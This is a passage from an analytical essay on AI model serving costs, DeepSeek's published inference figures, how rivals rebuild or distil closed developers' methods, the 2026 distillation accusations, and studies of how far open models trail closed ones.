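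$$\frac{(1+2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000}{50 \times 10^9} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds}.$$

DeepSeek alternates between two batches so that one can compute while the other communicates. Each layer then takes at least 242 microseconds, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. Some of what looks like skill in serving models comes from better hardware. Nvidia's rack-sized systems, for example, have connections 18 times as fast as DeepSeek's, which would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

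Speculative decoding produces more than one token per step. A small network predicts the next few tokens, the main model checks them in one pass, and the server keeps those before the first error. If the main model accepts each predicted token with probability 0.8, five predictions produce an average of $(1-0.8^6)/(1-0.8) \approx 3.7$ tokens per pass, including the one the main model always adds. This works well when the chip has spare computing capacity. Shan and colleagues found that it helps less, and can even reduce throughput, when batches are large. DeepSeek's newest version checks only the predictions likely to be accepted. It checks 30 per cent fewer, for a gain of 4 to 7 per cent in real use, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*.

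The last common method is to store numbers with fewer bits. Switching V4-Pro's experts from eight bits to four was one of the largest steps in AMD's improvement. DeepSeek also keeps V4.1-Flash's long-range cache in four bits, but uses eight for the short-range cache, which is more sensitive to rounding. This method is harder to use on older chips such as Nvidia's widely used H20, which can't do four-bit arithmetic. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how outsiders tuned V4-Pro for that chip.

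### DeepSeek's figures from 2025

In March 2025 DeepSeek described the system that served V3 and its reasoning model R1, and published a day's traffic and costs. In doing so it revealed how much work it got out of each chip, which was rare for a developer.

The hosting company Atlas Cloud reproduces the figures in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. The system took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion in 24 hours at the end of February. It found 56.3 per cent of the input in a cache on disk. Each server of eight Nvidia H800 chips processed about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

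Wenxuecity (2025) reported that the service cost $87,072 to run for the day. At R1's prices, all the day's tokens would have earned $562,027, for a profit equal to 545 per cent of the cost, or about 85 per cent of revenue. DeepSeek actually earned much less because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The 545 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of low running costs than of the company's profitability.

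Outsiders caught up with DeepSeek within about two months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the SGLang team, using open software on 96 Nvidia H100 chips, reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip server. This put the team ahead on both input and output, since DeepSeek's input figure falls to about 32,000 when cached tokens are excluded. But the team tested with 2,000-token prompts, whereas DeepSeek served real users with longer conversations and used the H800, a restricted version of the H100. The result shows that a capable team can reproduce a serving system whose design is public. Without DeepSeek's description, the team might have taken much longer.

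### What DeepSeek has released since

DeepSeek first described its serving system and has since published much of the code. In September 2026 it released libraries that handle matrix arithmetic and the traffic between experts on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Skill with these chips is still scarce. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* cites Epoch AI research that says Huawei sends engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code to the chips.

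In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its own service. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, notes that many of the underlying ideas were already in wide use. DeepSeek did not release the code that manages the cache and balances load between servers, saying it was too closely tied to its internal systems. Users also have to build the split between prefill and decoding themselves. According to ServerNews, the smallest efficient installation has 128 chips.

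On 1 December DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It also published measurements from a busy afternoon, comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with an unnamed competitor that industry observers take to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The figures below come from HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*.

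| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

The Huawei chip earned about 37 per cent as much per hour as the chip it was compared with. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek didn't say what either chip costs to buy, power or maintain, so the figures can't show which is the better investment.

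Software also made a large difference here. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the chip's decoding throughput rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second after DeepSeek improved the code and spread the experts over 64 chips instead of 32.

The cache probably matters more than either chip. Requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, but the server found 97.2 per cent of them in its cache, which left about 2,700 to process. A host that ran the same code with a poor cache would have to do many times as much prefill. The code that manages this cache is one of the parts DeepSeek has not released. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* confirms that a complete online service needs a cache system and load balancing in addition to the December code.

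### One model, eight hosts

Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts' prices and speeds give some idea of how widely serving skill has spread. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared eight hosts of the August version of V4-Pro on the same set of tasks. DeepSeek was the cheapest at $1.77 per task, followed by Novita at $1.86 and SiliconFlow at $2.52. Other hosts cost up to 7.6 times as much as DeepSeek. DigitalOcean was the fastest at 12.5 minutes per task, compared with 15.7 for Baseten, 18.1 for DeepSeek and 44.2 for SiliconFlow.

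At least two independent companies can therefore serve DeepSeek's model faster than DeepSeek does, and one of them, Novita, comes within about 5 per cent of DeepSeek's price. This is good evidence that competent serving is no longer rare, but weaker evidence that others can match DeepSeek's costs, because nobody outside Novita knows whether it makes money at that price.

The 7.6-fold range is also a poor measure of differences in skill. A host can answer faster by putting fewer users in each batch, but this raises the cost per token. Hosts also pay different amounts for chips and electricity, and want different profits. Some round the weights more coarsely than others. In an August comparison of an earlier version, Artificial Analysis labelled one cheap host as using four bits and another as using eight.

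Profit margin estimates suggest that the cost gap may still be large. Deutsche Bank put DeepSeek's gross margin for serving V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips at about 80 per cent, against about 30 per cent for its Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank warned that DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for its chips than others do. Zhipu's and MiniMax's own models may also be more expensive to run.

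### Why closed developers are harder to judge

Closed developers can use all these public methods, so they have little reason to be worse at serving than the independent hosts. It is much harder to tell whether they are better. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from V4-Pro, $30 from OpenAI and $25 from Anthropic. Those prices could reflect very efficient serving if the closed models are several times larger than V4-Pro, or high profits or wasteful software if they are about the same size. OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices to manage surging demand, which explains part of the difference.

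Independent hosts also can't redesign a model, however good their software is. DeepSeek's largest savings came from redesigning its model, which made the cache per token 437 times smaller than in its first generation. Like DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can design a model and its serving system together, and Google can design the chips as well. If one of them had found an equally good design, outsiders couldn't tell from its prices and speeds how many tokens it gets from each chip, a figure DeepSeek published for its own system in 2025.

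## Rebuilding closed methods from outside

Outsiders can't inspect a closed developer's methods, but they can try to rebuild them. If they succeed within a few months, secrecy gave the developer a lead of a few months at most. The known cases probably make closed methods look easier to rebuild than they are, because outsiders announce their successes and seldom mention failed attempts.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

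In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it didn't publish the method and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the training, and Anthropic released a reasoning model in February.

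Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, puts R1's training compute at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and o1's at a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$. These figures mainly compare the models underneath R1 and o1. Most of R1's compute went into pre-training its underlying model, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and that post-training added little. The figures therefore don't show that DeepSeek rebuilt the method with a tenth of the compute. If post-training, the step that made o1 new, really took little compute, any developer with a good pre-trained model could add it quickly once it knew how.

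The four-month gap only roughly measures how long the secret lasted. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer. But DeepSeek also needed time to train and test R1, so it may have worked out the method well before January. An Epoch AI essay repeats a rumour, which it describes as believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

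DeepSeek had a head start too, since it had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, months before o1 appeared. It may also have had help from OpenAI's models. After R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Even if DeepSeek did, it couldn't simply have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it. R1 is therefore fairly good evidence that a capable rival can rebuild a major method in less than half a year from little more than an announcement.

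### AlphaFold 2

A case from biology shows more clearly what the rebuilders knew. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team had to work without DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2, which came out on the same day as their own, 15 July 2021.

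According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare the protein with related sequences, and that a further module turned the result into a shape. The team didn't know the exact architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques.

On proteins from CASP14, the competition where DeepMind had shown AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one. AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 per cent, which is about half as far from a perfect score. Some of the difference may come from compute, because Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations and AlphaFold 2 used $3 \times 10^{21}$. The rest probably comes from details that DeepMind had not published.

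### GPT-3 and the value of knowing that something works

OpenAI published GPT-3's main settings but withheld the weights and training code. GPT-3 therefore shows how long a rebuild can take when the method is mostly public, but it isn't really a test of secrecy. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, who traced the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models.

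DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. But the first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3 was published. OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier considered close enough to count as a replication.

The main obstacle to rebuilding models like GPT-3 was compute, followed by finding people who could train them. Data and algorithmic ideas were not significant bottlenecks. Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed runs, compared with $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips explain much of the drop in cost, and better public software also helped.

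Cottier also estimated how far money could replace experience. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven developers had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience could do it, because the budget would cover more mistakes. On these figures, the best developers' know-how and hardware saved them about $8 million. The estimate is very rough, since Cottier's 90 per cent interval for the larger budget is $3 million to $30 million.

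By comparison, Cottier estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a replicator only about 8 per cent of the compute cost (with an interval of 1 to 20 per cent). If that still holds, hiding the settings makes copying somewhat more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more to speed up the development of similar models than anything else, including donated compute and free training software. Before GPT-3, DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but they hadn't realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale.

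In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had already begun training larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether the companies were reacting to the paper, the excitement that followed or inside information.

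A related estimate is that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. Cottier combined three guesses, which put the expected date 25, 2 and 12 months after the real one:

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}.$$

The first comes from the average trend in training compute. The second, which has the most weight, comes from how far the largest models usually stood above that trend. The third is based on a remark by one researcher. All this supports the view that OpenAI surprised its rivals, but the number could easily be wrong by half a year.

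Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched. It can be strong because a rival's success raises the expected return on a project. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million if it worked. A developer that gives it a 20 per cent chance expects to get back $6 million, so it doesn't start. Once a rival has a working product, the chance might rise to 80 per cent and the expected return to $24 million, which makes the project worth starting. The developer can also skip many approaches that don't fit what the rival has shown.

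A developer can't hide that a method works while selling a product built with it. When OpenAI announced o1, it told every other developer that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner, and this may have helped them more than the missing details hurt them. A developer can instead say nothing for a while. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, and thinks both delays probably slowed rivals significantly.

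### How much compute new methods take

Rivals that can't copy a method may still discover it for themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined how much compute this takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and noted the total speed of the chips. For scale, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second.

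| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in the original paper | Chip speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The standard design for language models | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps a network's internal numbers in a stable range | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits the memory needed for training across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
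| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention faster with the same result | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |

The experiments behind the Transformer used about one eight-thousandth of the compute later used for GPT-3. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a full model, though the checks may require many chips.

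Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict limits on computing. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries.

This may become less true. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median requirements for such innovations in 2028 will be $10^{24}$ operations and about 1,000 H100s, still far fewer chips than frontier developers used in 2025.

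The biggest problem with these figures is that they leave out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a result holds for larger models. Epoch AI finds that even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from everything the leaders publish, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A developer has to test a great many ideas, though any one of them may take little compute to test.

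The omission matters less for a rival that already knows roughly which idea worked, because it can skip most of the failures. Barnett's figures may be closer to the rival's real costs than to the original inventor's. But Barnett studied only pre-training methods in open models, so the figures don't cover post-training methods like the one behind o1, or anything that closed developers have kept secret.

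Epoch AI doubts that copying the leader's methods, even perfectly, can make up for having a tenth of the compute. The copier still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The leader can also copy from its rivals, especially those that publish.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model. This copies the teacher's abilities but doesn't reveal the methods that produced them. The student may become much better at mathematics, for example, but its developer doesn't learn which settings, tasks or graders made the teacher good at it.

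DeepSeek tried this with its own model. It used 800,000 examples to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models, several of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the text DeepSeek later used to pre-train V4-Pro. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Model | Weights in use (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
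| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a student seems to lose depends heavily on the test. MATH and AIME consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model with 7 billion weights is less than 5 points behind R1 on MATH, but 24 points behind on AIME and 22 behind on GPQA. The smallest model still solves 84 per cent of MATH, but scores only about 9 points above guessing on GPQA. A developer that reported only MATH could make the loss from distillation look small.

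The compute savings vary just as much. Compared with ordinary pre-training, distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA, but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI sees a gap this large as a reason not to trust either number as a general measure.

The broader evidence on how much distillation helps is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer weights than the models it distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the small models do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, though probably not ten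 times.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) as well as distillation to reason well in many settings. A developer that relies on distillation therefore still needs its own RL environments and the software to run them.

### The disputes of 2026

American developers say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee earlier that month.

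A rough conversion to tokens helps show how much the developers gained from the exchanges. Epoch AI multiplies Lambert's figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange by at least 10 million exchanges, which gives 100 billion tokens for MiniMax. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same rate, Moonshot AI would have collected 34 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models, so the February accusation, even if entirely true, explains little of DeepSeek's progress.

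The later accusations involve much more data. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, and says that the data helped train three generations of Qwen models. It also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot AI over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. DeepSeek's July exchanges can't have contributed to the first version of DeepSeek-V4, which came out in April.

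The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly to the February post when the article came out. The most direct reply came in July, after White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot AI employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that K3 had launched only two weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became public. Outside experts added that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output.

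Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic says Fable 5 launched on 9 June, which would make the gap about five weeks. That is too short for pre-training, but a developer could fit in a late round of fine-tuning and could have distilled older models long before. Still, Anthropic's September account of Moonshot AI's activity mentions Anthropic's Opus models but not Fable 5, so it doesn't support the specific claim about Fable.

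The Chinese government has replied more forcefully than the companies. On 8 September a US government advisory accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation "groundless" the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, while Moonshot AI declined to comment. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry argued distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot AI at the end of the month.

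Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count exchanges and trace accounts, but less well placed to know how the answers were used. It also has an interest in the outcome, since the February post also argues for export controls. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes a benefit plausible, but the research doesn't measure what Alibaba or Moonshot AI gained.

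If the details are right, distillation provides more than answers to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that its judgements could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the September report, Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and filter training data, and Alibaba used it to help build RL environments and for research on model architecture. A developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning, as Lambert argues, but it can use a rival's model for some of the preparation.

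This kind of help depends on continued access. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can cut off access by keeping its strongest model from the public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected customers and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. But by restricting the model, Anthropic also gives up most of the revenue from a general release.

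## Statistical studies of how much private methods matter

Statistics on many models might show how much private methods matter across the industry, which a few cases of successful copying can't. If two developers train with the same amount of compute at the same time and one gets a better model, something other than compute made the difference. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this reasoning to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

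### Separating compute from everything else

The three MIT researchers measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated each model's training compute with the usual formula, $6ND$, and then fitted this regression:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The left side is the log-odds of model $i$'s score $y_i$, which is 0 for a score of 50 per cent and about 1 for 73 per cent. Log-odds suit test scores because a model that already scores 95 per cent has little room to improve. On the right, $c_i$ is the training compute, and $\delta_t$ represents one of three release periods, to capture progress that all developers shared. The "secret sauce" term, $\nu_j$, is whatever makes developer $j$'s models better or worse than those of small developers with the same compute.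 The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to each model.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores and the identity of the developer explains 14 per cent. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

Compute matters much more for the best models. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, the source of their headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. They also divided the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 into its sources, and did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent.

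| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15 per cent: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the right-hand column, Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer effect contributed about equally to this reduction. So private methods seem to help more with lowering the compute that small models need than with improving the best model.

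### What an efficiency factor is worth

The regression coefficient for compute is 0.789, so tenfold more compute adds about 0.79 to the log-odds. This allows a conversion of any other effect into compute. An effect of size $\delta$ is worth as much as multiplying the compute by

$$M = 10^{\delta/0.789}.$$

Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.692, so a developer in the last period needed $10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$ times less compute than one in the first for the same score. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute requirement fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, halving every seven months or so. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on what such figures mean, lists three similar estimates, with halving times between six and eight months.

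The developer factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. To see what 60 is worth, take a small developer whose model scores 40 per cent. The log-odds are $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$. Microsoft's factor of 60.5 adds

$$0.79 \times \log_{10} 60.5 \approx 0.79 \times 1.78 \approx 1.41,$$

which brings the log-odds to 1.00 and the score to about 73 per cent. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 would bring it only to about 47 per cent.

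A jump from 40 to 73 per cent with no extra compute is large. But compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which adds $0.79 \times 3.7 \approx 2.9$, about twice Microsoft's whole advantage. Compute therefore dominates the left-hand column of the table, even though some developers are far more efficient than others.

It also limits what the 80 to 90 per cent figure can show about secrecy, because that figure covers models released at different times with very different amounts of compute. Rivals at any one time are much closer in compute. A developer with ten times the compute of a rival has an advantage of 0.79, which a developer effect of Microsoft's size would more than offset.

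Models from the same developer differ a lot in efficiency too. After the regression removes the effects of compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult competition problems, the factor is 186. A company with a reliably better method should get more consistent results. But some of the spread probably has other causes. Developers tune some models for special purposes, and the regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, so a company that improved quickly looks inconsistent.

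### Problems with the estimates

The study is least informative about the companies with the most secrets. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are about 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but none of these effects is statistically significant. Taken at face value, the standard error for OpenAI implies a 95 per cent interval from one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency.

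Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models or the amount of training text, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that tracks AI models. Their figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4, and 60 times its estimate for GPT-5. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution to the improvement falls from 2.9 to 2.1. The odd result that GPT-4.5 was very inefficient, with an effect of −1.3 relative to Llama 2, also mostly disappears.

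The starting point is also questionable. The comparison of best models starts with Llama 2 70B and leaves out GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months earlier and which Epoch AI estimates took 26 times as much compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, frontier compute grew about 190-fold even on the high estimate, not 5,000-fold.

To address possible doubts about the closed models, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute still makes the largest contribution, at +1.5. But this check has its own problem, because it puts V3's compute at $10^{25.8}$ operations, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The researchers probably counted all 671 billion of V3's weights, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token.

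With the lower figure, compute contributes only about +0.5 to an improvement of about 1.8, based on the two scores. Most of the gain would then come from better methods of some kind. (The published table gives a total of +2.5 for this comparison, but its parts add up to +1.2, so it has another error.) This correction keeps the rest of the regression unchanged. Recalculating the compute of every mixture-of-experts model could change the coefficient itself, and would probably raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency above 2.3.

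The coefficient isn't very stable. Tenfold more compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds among the larger half of the major developers' models, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. With a coefficient of 0.47, GPT-4.5's compute would add 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. That would still be the largest single contribution, but only about two-thirds of the improvement. Errors in the compute estimates tend to pull a coefficient like this towards zero, though, so the true value may be higher.

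The $6ND$ formula also misses some compute, because it covers the text a model was trained on but not the attempts the model generates during RL. This mattered less before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The study excludes ten reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. When they are included, progress at the frontier depends less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

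The formula $6ND$ would now fail badly, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from August 2026 shows. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. A regression on $6ND$ would give the two models nearly the same compute and attribute the whole improvement to something specific to GLM-5.3.

Finally, a developer effect may not come from secret methods. The study defines it to include data, engineering skill and the use of other models as teachers. The two highest factors belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, which described their methods publicly. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a larger model and retraining the rest on the original model's outputs. In both cases, the formula leaves out the compute used for the larger models,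 so part of the apparent efficiency comes from that earlier compute.

There seems to be little published criticism of the study itself so far. In their appendices, Mertens and colleagues answer several possible objections, for example by changing the shape of the curve and by measuring time in quarters or months instead of three long periods, and the results barely change. None of these checks addresses how to count the weights of a mixture of experts, or the absence of RL.

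The studies support fairly modest conclusions. More compute clearly gives better models, and developers differ in efficiency by more than chance would explain. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is much less certain, and it describes a period before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

### How many months the followers trail

For later models, the best statistics come from a simpler measurement, the time open-weight or Chinese models take to match the best closed ones. The two groups overlap heavily, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The measured time depends a great deal on the test.

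Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on Artificial Analysis's index of public benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put the model about six months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber tasks.

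GLM-5.2's standing against other models differs mainly between public and private tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9 per cent. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

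*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern more generally. Open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI also gives, is that open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public tests.

Cyber tests matter to governments because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 short cyber tasks and several long simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes summaries of more recent results for other skills.

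| Measured by | Date (2026) | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, several fields | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
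| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

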